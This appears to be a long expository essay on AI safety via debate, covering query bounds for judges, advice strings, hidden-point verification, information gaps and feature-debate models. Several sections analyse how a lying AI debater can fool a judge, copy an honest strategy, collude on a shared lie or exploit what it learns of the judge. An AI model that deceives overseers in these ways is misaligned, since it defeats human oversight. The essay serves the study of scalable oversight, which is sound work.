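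The full table has 15 rows, including one for each of the eight ways to read three bits. For a judge that reads 20 bits of a debate about a 1,000-bit input, it would have about two million. In general, the table qualifies as an advice string because it has fewer than 2nᵃ rows, which is a polynomial number, and its contents depend only on the length of the input. A polynomial-time judge that receives the table can look up each move without knowing why the move is right or how anyone found the table.

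### Twenty bits or forty-three

*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". That figure is log n, the fewest queries any judge could make if every input bit matters. The theorem's guarantee depends on the size of the judge's circuit, as the table shows for an input of this length.

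| Gates in the judge's circuit | Bits the judge reads | Length of Alice's list of gate values |
|---|---|---|
| n | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| n² | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| n³ | 63 | 125 petabytes |

Which row applies depends on the problem. According to Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, a problem that a machine can solve with S bits of memory has a debate in which the judge's circuit needs about S² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. If solving the problem takes a million bits of memory, the judge reads 43 bits, perhaps a few more. Some of the hardest problems in PSPACE require the judge to read less. For deciding whether a formula with alternating "there is" and "for every" is true, the circuit's size is close to proportional to n. Doubling the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads, so the total stays fairly close to 23 bits.

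So the figure of 20 is too low, by a factor of two or three in some cases, but the paper's broader point still holds, because 63 bits is very little to read. The length of Alice's list is a bigger problem, because Alice has to write it and Bob has to search it for an error, even though the judge never reads most of it.

Proving that some problem needs much more than log n bits would be hard, because even a lower bound of log n + 6 for a problem in NP would show that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The record at the time of the paper was about 5n. OpenAI has since proved that checking a list for repeated items takes more than any fixed multiple of n gates, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) uses Lean to extend that result to ordinary circuits. However, a problem that needs large circuits doesn't necessarily have a high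 DQC.

### Choosing what to read at random

Older results seem to do better than log n. Condon and her co-authors proved in the 1990s that, for any problem in PSPACE, a judge who picks places at random needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question is.

For this to work, a false claim has to affect bits throughout the transcript, or a few random checks would probably miss it. Drucker therefore makes the debaters write in a code designed for conversations over noisy lines. If the answer is "no", the honest debater can force the transcript to differ, in a fixed share of its bits, from every transcript that would win for the other side. The debater arguing for "yes" then adds a specially formatted proof that the judge would accept the transcript, and the judge checks a few random bits of the transcript and the proof. A single check can still miss a false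 claim, so the judge has to repeat the check to be confident.

These judges read the whole input, but the constant counts only the bits they read of the debate. Most of the advantage disappears once input bits count too. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that even a randomized judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log n − 3 bits if all n input bits matter, which is about 17 bits for a million-bit input.

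The two approaches also choose where to check differently. If the original judge's circuit has s gates, Drucker's judge uses slightly more than log s random bits to choose where to look, while the judge in cross-examination reads about log s bits from Bob. I think Bob's method suits human judges better. He leads them to one step of an argument they may be able to understand, whereas a few bits of an error-resilient code would mean nothing to them.

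### What the judge still needs

The main theorem requires a circuit for the judge, and nobody has one for human judgment. The paper lists debates that call on human judgment among its open problems, along with judges whose workings are hidden, such as large language models. Its claim that human effort grows only with log n therefore holds for a person who checks mechanical steps, but the theorem doesn't establish it for debates that depend on the person's own judgment.

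The judge also needs reliable access to every bit of the input, even though it reads very few. In the alarm debate, it checks only one alarm, but it can't know in advance which one. If Bob names an alarm in a building the judge can't enter, the protocol gives no verdict. Bob can also steer the judge to a wrong record, just as he can steer it to a question that people misjudge. If every alarm in a warehouse is broken but the records list one as working, Bob wins by naming that alarm.

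A judge that can look up any bit but has time to read only a few therefore has a computation gap. If it can't look up a bit that matters, it has an information gap, which reading more of the transcript may not close.

The theorem also relies on debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited. The bound based on circuit size gives a partial answer. An honest Alice only has to run the circuit once, and an honest Bob only has to search her list for a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. An ordinary laptop could do either job for a circuit with a million gates, but no known machine could play Go perfectly on a large board, as the main theorem requires.

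## Background knowledge as a fixed string of advice

The table that showed the judge where to look in *Debate is efficient with your time* is an advice string, a text the judge has before anyone asks the question. People bring similar background knowledge to everything they judge. A tax inspector, for example, has training, rules of thumb and a few memorised figures before seeing this year's accounts. In *QMA/qpoly ⊆ PSPACE/poly*, Aaronson compares advice to the help of an infinitely wise thesis adviser who is too busy to find out what each student is working on, so she gives them all the same advice and hopes it covers their problems.

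P/poly is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with an advice string of polynomial length. PSPACE/poly, the class that debate can settle while the judge reads about log n bits, allows polynomial memory and any amount of time. Theorists call both classes *nonuniform* because the machine can receive a different advice string for each length of question.

Advice can be very short and still help. The Miller–Rabin test tries random numbers in search of evidence that a given number isn't prime. For numbers of up to 32 bits, a judge given the advice "2, 7, 61" doesn't need to choose at random, because every number that isn't prime fails the test with at least one of those three.

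Advice can supply information that no machine could compute. Suppose a question consists of n ones in a row and asks whether computer program number n ever stops. No machine can answer every such question, but one bit of advice for each length is enough. The theorems require only that a suitable string exists. They don't address how a judge would acquire it, for instance by learning from examples.

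### Advice compared with an oracle

An oracle for questions of 100 bits holds about 10³⁰ answers, and the judge must use a query to see each one. An advice string might hold only a few thousand bits, but the judge has all of them without making any queries. In the review of caffeine studies, the oracle is the rater who will assess any study on request, and the advice is what the judge already knows about how studies go wrong.

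If an oracle rarely answers "yes", advice can replace it. Suppose a pharmacist wants to know which pairs of drugs are dangerous together. Ten thousand drugs form about 50 million pairs, but if only 500 pairs are dangerous, a list of those 500 gives the same answers as an oracle. If half the pairs were dangerous and followed no pattern, the list would need about 25 million entries.

An oracle is *sparse* if the number of n-bit queries that get a "yes" never exceeds some fixed power of n. P/poly contains exactly the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with the help of a sparse oracle. Advice can replace a sparse oracle by listing every query that gets a "yes", up to the longest query the machine has time to write. A machine that runs for n³ steps can't write a query longer than n³ bits, so the list has polynomial length. A sparse oracle can also replace advice by answering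 queries such as "Is bit 57 of the string for length 100 a 1?", which let the machine recover the whole string bit by bit.

Human judgment is unlikely to be sparse, since people would say "yes" to a large share of the questions a debate might raise. A judge could be given human judgments as advice only if they followed patterns that a short text could describe.

### What a short string cannot hold

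Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,048,576 times out of the judge's sight, and the judge must say how one of the tosses landed. Identifying the toss takes 20 bits. The judge has 10,000 bits of notes, about 200 words, written by someone who saw every toss but didn't know which one the judge would be asked about.

If the judge follows a fixed procedure, each possible set of notes leads to one list of answers. There are 2^10,000 possible sets of notes and 2^1,048,576 possible records of the tosses. The share of records for which some set of notes gives the right answer about every toss is therefore at most

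2^10,000 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,038,576.

In general, k bits of advice can select at most 2ᵏ functions, while there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n-bit questions to yes-or-no answers.

Settling for mostly right answers doesn't help much. For nearly all records, the best possible 10,000-bit note would give the right answer for fewer than 56% of the tosses, compared with about half for guessing. More computing time doesn't help either, because the counting argument depends only on the number of possible notes.

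The same limit applies to debate. For given rules and notes, perfect play leads to one verdict on each question, so each set of notes still produces only one list of answers. The debaters saw the coins, but this doesn't help the judge, who cannot tell which of them is reporting the tosses correctly.

The counting argument is about functions in general, most of which are as patternless as coin tosses. Many subjects are more regular. For example, the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and can be used to answer an unlimited number of questions. So the argument shows that a short text can't hold a large body of unrelated facts, but it doesn't show how much of medicine or law such a text could give a judge.

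### Stored facts and stored calculations

Advice can make up for the judge's limited computation or for its missing information. Advice that contains the prime factors of a 600-digit number saves the judge a calculation, while advice that contains the result of a coin toss supplies a missing fact. The definition of P/poly does not distinguish between the two.

The program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case of stored work, because mathematicians took more than three centuries to find the proof it prints.

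A stored fact, such as how a coin landed, differs from a stored calculation, such as the factors of a number, because only the fact could have been otherwise. A mathematical function pairs questions with answers but doesn't mark which answers could have been different. A theorem about P/poly or PSPACE/poly therefore can't show whether the advice saves the judge time or supplies missing facts. Whoever applies the theorem has to work that out from the subject matter.

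### Checking any answer with one hidden point

The counting limit assumes that each set of notes leads to one list of answers. This assumption fails if the notes are random and hidden from an untrusted prover who knows the facts. *Quantum Information and the PCP Theorem* (Raz, 2005) showed that a judge with short advice of this kind can check a single prover's answer to any yes-or-no question.

A record of four tosses is enough to show how this works. Number the tosses (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the first and last tosses landed heads, this polynomial matches the record:

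g(x, y) = 1 − x − y + 2xy.

It is the record's *multilinear extension*, the only polynomial that gives the right result at all four points and contains no squares or higher powers of x or y. Like the formulas in Shamir's protocol, it can also be evaluated at other points. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

A trusted source picks a random point, say (11, 15), and gives the judge the point and the value of g there, which is 305, or 2 modulo 101. The prover knows the whole record but not the point. Someone then asks about toss (1, 0), which landed tails.

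1. The judge draws the line through (1, 0) and the hidden point, and writes it as (1 + 2t, 3t). The question is at t = 0 and the hidden point is at t = 5, a label the judge picked at random.
2. The judge sends the line to the prover but keeps the label secret. The prover replies with a formula for g along the line. The true formula is t + 12t².
3. The judge tries t = 5 and gets 305, or 2, which matches the notes. It then reads off the answer at t = 0, which is 0, or tails.

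A prover who wants the judge to believe "heads" needs a formula that gives 1 at t = 0, such as 1 + t + 12t². At t = 5 this formula gives 306, which reduces to 3, and the judge rejects it.

A cleverer lie does little better. The judge accepts only formulas with no power above t², and two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of t. The hidden point is equally likely to have any of the 100 labels other than 0, so a lie survives with probability at most 2 in 100. For questions of n bits, the multilinear extension has degree at most n along any line, as Aaronson (2018), in *PDQP/qpoly = ALL*, notes. If F is the set of numbers used in the arithmetic and |F| is its size, a false answer survives with probability at most

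n / (|F| − 1).

The table shows how much hidden advice the judge needs to bring this down to one in a million.

| Length of question, n | Number of possible questions | Size of F | Hidden advice, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 million | 525 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 100 million | 2,727 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 1 billion | 30,030 |

So 525 hidden bits let the judge check any one of the million tosses, although 10,000 fixed bits aren't enough to determine them all. The hidden bits alone don't determine the answer, because they are consistent with a vast number of records. They work as a check because the source could have picked any point, so the prover has to send a formula that is likely to pass at whichever one the judge holds.

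If the record has no pattern, an honest prover in this protocol has to go through all 2ⁿ entries to work out the formula. A laptop can do this for a million tosses, but no physical machine could do it for 10³⁰. Raz's theorem covers every function, even those no computer can calculate, because it assumes a prover with unlimited power.

Raz states the theorem for quantum advice, although the judge and the prover exchange only ordinary messages. The advice is a quantum state that encodes every point together with its value, and measuring it gives the judge a random point and its value. Aaronson, in *Are Quantum States Exponentially Long Vectors?*, pointed out that the result has nothing to do with quantum computing and works just as well with random classical advice. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication*, attribute the classical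 version to Raz, but Raz's paper contains only the quantum one.

### Why the prover must not see the point

If the prover knew the hidden point was at t = 5, it could send 1 + 81t. This equals 406 at t = 5, which is 2 modulo 101 and matches the notes, but it gives the false answer "heads" at t = 0. According to Aaronson, random advice that the prover can see is no more powerful than fixed advice, so the counting limit applies again.

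The judge also needs a new hidden point for each question. The prover knows that the hidden point is somewhere on the line it receives for the first question, and a second question's line through the same point would normally cross the first only there, revealing the point. At 525 bits a point, checking about 2,000 tosses would take as much advice as the complete record. Raz also describes a way to check several answers at once with a single point, by sending a plane or a larger space instead of a line, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of answers.

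*Stream Verification* (Thaler, 2015) reports that most protocols of this type have the same restriction to a single query. Protocols that rely on cryptography typically let the verifier reuse its secret, but they protect only against provers with limited computing power.

The judge must also be able to ask the prover a question. Aaronson considers a judge who can only listen, and who compares the prover's "specific but unreliable assertions" with a trusted source's "vague but reliable advice". For the million tosses, the source could divide the record into 1,024 blocks of 1,024 tosses and encode each block so that changing any toss changes a large share of the encoded bits. The source then gives the judge one bit from each encoded block, all from the same randomly chosen position. The prover sends the whole block containing the toss in question, and the judge encodes it and compares the bit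 at that position with the source's bit for that block.

This takes about a thousand bits from each of them, and Aaronson proves that a judge who only listens can't do much better. The length of the advice multiplied by the length of the prover's message has to grow in proportion to 2ⁿ. For 100-bit questions, if the two are about equally long, each is on the order of 10¹⁵ bits. A judge who can send the prover a line through the hidden point needs only a few thousand bits. The judge's message has to depend on that point, so sending random bits unrelated to the advice would not give the judge this power.

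### Where the trusted value comes from

The judge has to be sure that the value in the notes is right. If the source makes a mistake, the judge will reject an honest prover. If the prover supplies the notes, it can choose a value that fits its lie. Raz assumes that the source is completely trustworthy.

Sometimes the judge can produce its own advice. *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2023) describes a verifier that sees a long stream of data but has too little memory to store it. The verifier keeps a short "fingerprint", the value of a polynomial that encodes the data at a secret random point, and can later use it to check what a prover says about any one item. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a retailer that can't store all its transactions and asks a cloud company how many pairs of blue jeans the retailer has ever sold.

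Thaler explains how to compute such a value in a single pass. Suppose the judge secretly chooses the point (11, 15) before watching the four tosses. Each toss's weight is the product of two factors. The first factor is 11 if the toss's first coordinate is 1 and 1 − 11 if it is 0, and the second factor is computed the same way from the second coordinate and 15. The judge adds up the weights of the tosses that land heads. Toss (0, 0) contributes (−10) × (−14) = 140 and toss (1, 1) contributes 11 × 15 = 165, for a total of 305, which is 2 modulo 101. For a million tosses, the judge has to remember only the 20 coordinates of its point and the running total.

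By the strict definition, this judge afterwards has an information gap about each toss, because many records would have produced the same total. But changing any single toss would almost certainly have changed the total, so a prover who remembers the record can supply the missing tosses without the judge having to trust it. This works only because the judge, or someone the judge trusts, once had access to every toss.

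Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, use the same kind of fingerprint in a debate. The verifier knows a circuit but not its input. In place of the input, it gets the value of the input's low-degree extension, a polynomial like g, at one random point. Two provers, one of them honest, argue over the circuit's output, so the verifier can judge it without the computing time needed to evaluate the circuit. For a circuit of depth d, a protocol with r rounds needs communication of about d^(1/r), multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. At a depth of 10,000, going from one round to two reduces the main factor from 10,000 to 100.

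### Knowledge the debaters don't know about

Human judges can also benefit from keeping some of their knowledge private. Police often withhold details of a crime so they can check whether a confession matches them. Similarly, an AI debater that doesn't know which facts the judge can check risks being caught whenever it makes a false statement.

An ordinary secret, however, protects the judge much less than a hidden point. If the judge secretly remembers how toss 17 landed, it can catch a lie about toss 17 but not about any other toss. A hidden point works better because changing one toss changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere. Human knowledge is connected to some extent, so a false explanation for a ship's late arrival might conflict with what the judge remembers about the weather. But a careful liar can look for a falsehood that conflicts with little else, and no theorem limits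 how often such falsehoods exist.

A judge's private knowledge is also hard to keep from a debater in training. An AI system may have trained on the same textbooks the judge has read, and in Lechner and colleagues' model, debaters learn about the judge from its verdicts. A judge who relies on secrets therefore keeps needing new ones, such as measurements the debaters have never seen.

Secrecy doesn't hurt an honest prover in Raz's protocol, because the true formula is right at every point on the line. In protocols that use human judgment as an oracle, however, an honest debater has to predict what people will say, so keeping the judge's knowledge private could make the debater lose by making the judge's answers harder to predict.

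## Claims about facts the judge cannot check

The hidden point protects a judge only if someone the judge trusts has seen the facts. Often no such person has, and the judge must rely on what the debaters say. Irving and colleagues met this problem when they considered questions with too much material to show a person, such as which article about cats is the best on the internet. They let the debaters reveal small parts of the material, such as a passage from a web page, provided that the revealed part "cannot be a lie". Without that condition, debate is useless, as it is when debaters argue about how a coin landed and nobody ever reveals the coin.

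### Two worlds with the same transcript

Irving and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short. Suppose Alice and Bob both saw a coin land, and the judge can learn the result only from them. Alice argues that it landed heads, and Bob argues that it landed tails. Alice has an honest strategy for the world in which it landed heads, which covers her opening statement and her answer to every objection. Bob has one for the world in which it landed tails.

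1. In the heads world, Alice plays her honest strategy. Bob lies by saying exactly what he would honestly have said if the coin had landed tails.
2. In the tails world, Bob plays his honest strategy, and Alice lies by saying what she would honestly have said if the coin had landed heads.
3. The same two strategies meet in both worlds, so they produce the same transcript.
4. Everything else the judge has is also the same, so the judge gives the same verdict in both worlds. In one of them it is wrong, although the honest debater made no mistake.

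The argument works for any information gap. Letting the judge ask questions doesn't help, because the judge would ask the same questions and get the same replies in both worlds. More time to think doesn't help, because the judge would be thinking about the same material. Stronger debaters don't help either, because a liar in one world can copy whatever a strong honest debater would say in the other.

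The result is the same if the debaters or the judge act at random, because the judge still rules "heads" with the same probability p in both worlds. A valid debate requires p to be at least c in the heads world and at most s in the tails world. No value of p meets both conditions, since c is above ½ and s is below it.

The liar must be able to say and show what an honest debater would in the other world. This takes no skill if the honest debater could only make assertions, but it may be impossible if they could show evidence that nobody can fake. The liar must also know which other world would look the same to the judge. The prover in Raz's protocol doesn't know this because the judge's point is secret.

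Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, include the judge's access to facts in the definition of a debate. Their model has a set of possible worlds and a list of experiments. From each experiment, the judge can learn only that the real world belongs to some smaller set. The judge runs one experiment after the arguments end. In their main analysis, debaters make only true claims about individual features of the world, on the grounds that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and punish it. The threat of a single test can keep debaters honest about many claims, but every claim needs a test that could expose it if it were false. If no experiment can test a feature, a debate about it is like the debate about the coin.

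### One bit the judge doesn't read

Theorem 13 of *Debate is efficient with your time* uses the same construction to show how much a judge must read. In the debate about fire alarms, suppose every warehouse except number 7 has a working alarm, and every alarm in warehouse 7 is broken except possibly alarm 300.

If alarm 300 is broken, the answer is "no", and an honest Alice names warehouse 7. If it works, the answer is "yes", and an honest Bob replies by naming alarm 300. The transcript "warehouse 7, alarm 300" could therefore come from an honest Alice facing a lying Bob or from a lying Alice facing an honest Bob, and only the bit for alarm 300 distinguishes the two cases.

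The theorem covers every function f that depends on all n bits of its input, so for each position i there are two inputs that differ only at i and have different answers. The proof builds one transcript for both inputs by interleaving two honest strategies. Throughout the debate, Alice sends what she would honestly send on the "no" input and Bob sends what he would honestly send on the "yes" input, each responding to the messages so far. A judge who doesn't read bit i must give the same verdict on both inputs.

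If a judge follows a fixed procedure for choosing what to read and reads fewer than log n − 3 bits, there are fewer than n/8 places it could ever look, across all possible debates. For at least seven-eighths of the positions, it never reads the bit that matters, so it is wrong on one input of each corresponding pair. On an input picked at random from all the pairs, it is therefore wrong at least 7/16 of the time. A judge that chooses its procedure at random does no better on average, so it must be wrong that often on some input. To keep its error rate to a third on every input, a judge must therefore read at least log n − 3 bits.

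Given the same transcript, a judge who has unlimited time but can't enter warehouse 7 will be wrong in one of the two cases, even after inspecting every alarm in the other 1,023 warehouses.

### Accepting lies or rejecting truths

A debate is sound if false claims can't win, and complete if true claims can. If the judge can't check a fact but is allowed to leave the question open, it can choose which of these two properties to give up.

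| What the judge does when Alice says heads and Bob says tails | If the coin landed heads | If the coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always believes Alice | The truth wins | The lie wins |
| Picks a side at random | The truth wins half the time | The truth wins half the time |
| Leaves the question open | Nobody wins | Nobody wins |

The judge rules "heads" equally often in both worlds, so it accepts the truth in the heads world exactly as often as it accepts the lie in the tails world. A judge that accepts lies at most 1% of the time in each world therefore accepts the truth at most 1% of the time too. Background knowledge can improve the judge's average accuracy. If 90% of such coins land heads, a judge that always rules "heads" is right 90% of the time, but it would do just as well without the debate.

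The judge needs a third verdict, besides "yes" and "no", that leaves the question open. A judge who must answer "yes" or "no" can't reject every unsupported claim, because rejecting one means accepting its opposite. For example, a judge who rules that a drug has no rare side effect because nobody has shown one has accepted an unsupported claim that the drug is safe.

Sam Bowman describes a judge with this third option in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and Anthropic. Debaters have to support factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. If neither side gives fully satisfactory reasons, the judge stays at 50–50, even if one side argued much better. Bowman calls this "precision over recall", meaning that many debates can end without an answer as long as the answers they do produce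 are right.

The rule only partly solves the problem, because a link lets the judge read a paper but not check that the trial it reports took place. Bowman's group also tested debates between people about stories of which the judge could see only short excerpts. After months of practice, the judges were right about 84% of the time, but on 6% or 7% of the questions they confidently chose the wrong answer.

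UK AISI describes a similar trade-off in prover-estimator debate, the older protocol that Li and colleagues improved on. The protocol gives no answer when small errors in the debaters' probabilities could change the result, so it is safe for all questions but useful only for some.

For supervising AI, losing completeness is usually the smaller harm. Irving and colleagues regard honest ignorance as fine but think that successful lies could be disastrous. Lechner and colleagues add a reason that concerns training. For any constant d above 1, they construct a learning problem that debaters can master after d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k, whatever the learning method. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong answers lead to only slightly more than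 k mistakes in the long run. A judge fooled about a few hidden facts could therefore do damage well beyond those facts. (Their judges always rule one way or the other, so the result doesn't measure the cost of leaving questions open.)

If Lechner and colleagues are right that AI's main advantage will be knowing facts that people haven't learned, a judge who ignores unsupported claims will lose much of the help AI could give. Barnes and colleagues accepted a similar loss when they chose questions for their physics debates. They had tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed clearly what happens, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. They dropped such questions because they don't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that empirical evidence exists.

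### Rewarding admitted ignorance

Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If debaters didn't have to justify their ignorance, they could claim it on every question. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to show that Bali has a clear advantage.

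They have in mind questions that the debaters can't answer or that would take too long to debate. The coin is different because both debaters know how it landed. Alice can't honestly say she doesn't know, but she can say that neither of them can prove it to the judge. That claim is true in both worlds, so the two-worlds argument doesn't stop the judge from accepting it. If it were false, Bob could refute it by showing the coin. Rewarding Alice's answer keeps the judge from accepting a lie, but the judge still doesn't learn how the coin landed.

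The judge also needs a standard of proof. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. A sceptic could argue this about nearly any empirical question. Developers would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which Alice gives an answer when she should admit ignorance and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

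### Catching a liar in a contradiction

A lie may conflict with other things the judge knows. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice says the middle of a small, thin rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says it is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie to answer each reply, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie.

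But the game ends with a pixel that nobody can fake. Without it, Bob could describe a complete, ordinary photograph of a dog in long grass and never contradict himself, because such a photograph could exist. The liar in the two-worlds argument is likewise consistent, because everything the liar says would be true in the other world.

Cross-examination has the same limit. It can catch a debater who changes the story, but if every copy of Bob describes the same dog, the judge, who can't see the photograph, can't tell that it shows a cat. Questioning helps when it rules out worlds that don't fit what the judge knows, but it settles the matter only if all the remaining worlds give the same answer.

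### When both debaters agree

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any claim that both accept counts as true. If Alice and Bob both say that the coin landed heads, the judge concludes that it did. But a dishonest Bob can say "tails", and the judge then knows that one of them is lying but not which one.

Irving and colleagues point out that their rules don't force anyone to lie, because both debaters may give the same answer. But the rules don't reward Bob for agreeing about the coin. If the judge stays at 50–50 whenever the debaters disagree, Bob gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth.

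Economists have studied how a decision-maker can get the truth from two experts whose reports can't be checked. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, consider experts who share a goal that differs from the decision-maker's. Suppose two agents who both want to sell a house inspect its roof together and report separately to the buyer. If their reports differ, the buyer walks away, which is worse for both agents than selling at the lower price a bad roof would bring. Neither agent gains by lying alone, so both can do well by telling the truth.

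The buyer can punish a lie without knowing who lied, because walking away hurts both agents. A judge in a zero-sum debate can't punish both debaters, because whatever Alice loses, Bob gains. The order of the reports may also matter. Atakan and colleagues cite earlier work in which two fully informed experts could be relied on to reveal everything when they reported at the same time, but not when they reported in turn, as debaters usually do.

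Irving and colleagues considered dropping the zero-sum rule and rewarding both debaters when they act honestly. They rejected the idea because, without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could agree on the same lie. If both say "tails" when the coin landed heads, the judge hears exactly what two honest debaters would say if it had landed tails. The buyer's threat to walk away has the same weakness, since it deters an agent from lying alone but not two agents from lying together.

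Agreement is therefore good evidence only if at least one debater is truthful, an assumption that Chen and colleagues think may be unrealistic. Two copies of one AI system could also agree on a falsehood without intent to deceive, because both learned it from the same text.

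## Evidence that debaters can reveal but not falsify

A judge who can't check a fact is better off if the debaters can show real evidence, which they can withhold but not alter. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models this by requiring each message to contain the truth but not necessarily the whole truth, as when a prosecutor presents only the evidence that points to guilt. Each item shown rules out some possible worlds and so narrows the judge's information gap, although a hidden item could still change the answer.

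### Pixels from a hidden digit

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits was an early test of debate in which debaters can reveal evidence but not falsify it. Two AI debaters saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of digits from 0 to 9, and took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total. The judge, a small neural network, saw only those pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

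The experimenters trained the judge on random pixels. It identified 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. The debaters chose their moves with a search program that tested thousands of continuations against the judge itself, so they knew how it would react. In the main version, the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. The honest debater got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies, each in a separate game.

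| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, liar commits to a digit | After debate, no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Commitment helps because the honest debater then knows which claim to refute. If the liar says that a 4 is a 9, the honest debater needs to reveal only the pixels that distinguish the two. Without commitment, the liar could push the judge towards whichever wrong digit best fitted the pixels revealed so far, and won if the judge guessed wrong.

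The pixels were authentic, and the judge had learned in training roughly what digits look like. But it treated the debaters' pixels as if they had been chosen at random, so a liar could mislead it by revealing the strokes that a 5 shares with an 8. Most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s. The rules probably contributed, because they let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke, so an honest debater couldn't refute "8" by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a line.

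### An unused pixel as an admission

In the cat-or-dog game, each debater may reveal only one pixel, but can describe others in words, so the limit matters less than it seems to. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it is brown, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can treat her claim as conceded. Alice could truthfully describe a thousand pixels without the judge looking at any of them.

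As in the debate about category theory, the judge relies on the opponent to object to anything false. The judge can also learn from Bob's silence only when a pixel could refute the claim. If Alice says that her neighbour took the photograph in 2015, Bob may know that this is false but have no pixel that proves it.

### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey generalize the digit experiment in a model called *feature debate*. A world w is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge doesn't, but it knows the prior π, which gives the probability of every possible world. The debate has four steps:

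1. The debaters state their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing the true value of one feature, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge works out f̂, the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed values, weighted by their probability.
4. The first debater receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second loses the same amount.

The answer closer to the judge's final estimate wins, and the debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. This judge can do calculations of any length, so it has no computation gap. Its only limit is that it sees at most 2N features.

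If the answer depends on at most N features, perfect play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If it depends on N + 1, the error can reach 1, the maximum.

The error can shrink gradually when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a used car is reliable. Five facts bear on the question, and each multiplies the odds by a fixed amount: 4 for a full service history, 2 for each of three smaller good signs, and 1/8 for an old accident. Together they give odds of 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/8 = 4 to 1, or 80%. In the model, the true answer is 80% even if the car breaks down next week, because that is what all the evidence supports.

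Each debater does best by showing the strongest facts for their own side. The debater arguing against the car has only the accident to show, and fills any other turns with irrelevant facts.

| Facts each debater may show | Final odds that the car is reliable | Judge's estimate | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ÷ 8 = ½ | 33% | 47 |
| 2 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 3 | 16 ÷ 8 = 2 | 67% | 13 |
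| 4 | 32 ÷ 8 = 4 | 80% | 0 |

If each debater can reveal one fact, the best answer for both is 33%, although both know that the full evidence supports 80%. They agree on a wrong answer without colluding, because their reward depends on the judge's estimate. In general, the error depends on the evidence the judge has not seen, and it disappears if the unseen evidence on the two sides balances.

The judge also needs a sound prior. A judge who wrongly starts at 10 to 1 against the car ends at 29% even after seeing all five facts. The prior has to include the weight of each fact too. A judge with no idea how often unreliable cars have a full service history can't know that such a history multiplies the odds by 4.

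In another version, the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time. If the first feature can account for at most half of the variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, and so on, Kovařík and Carey bound the error by L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is the most that the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. With 100 digits each, the error is at most about a thousandth of L. (The printed proof contains an arithmetic slip, but a corrected calculation still supports the bound at this length.)

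### Questions that mislead the judge

Some questions are harder to argue on one side than on the other. For example, a machine might be safe only if all eleven of its parts are sound, while each debater can show the judge only ten features. If all the parts are sound, the honest debater shows ten of them and the opponent shows irrelevant features, such as the paint. The judge's final estimate that the machine is safe is then the chance that the eleventh part is sound. If half of all such parts are sound, that estimate is 50%. If only one in a thousand is sound, the estimate is 0.1%, which is almost completely wrong because the machine is safe.

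Other questions can't be answered until every fact is revealed. If the judge wants to know whether an even number of eleven switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off, seeing ten of them doesn't help. Either debater can keep one switch hidden, so the best answer for both is 50%. If switches are usually off, the judge is also overconfident, because it assumes that all the unseen ones are off. Each "on" switch that a debater reveals then moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, which gives the last speaker a great advantage.

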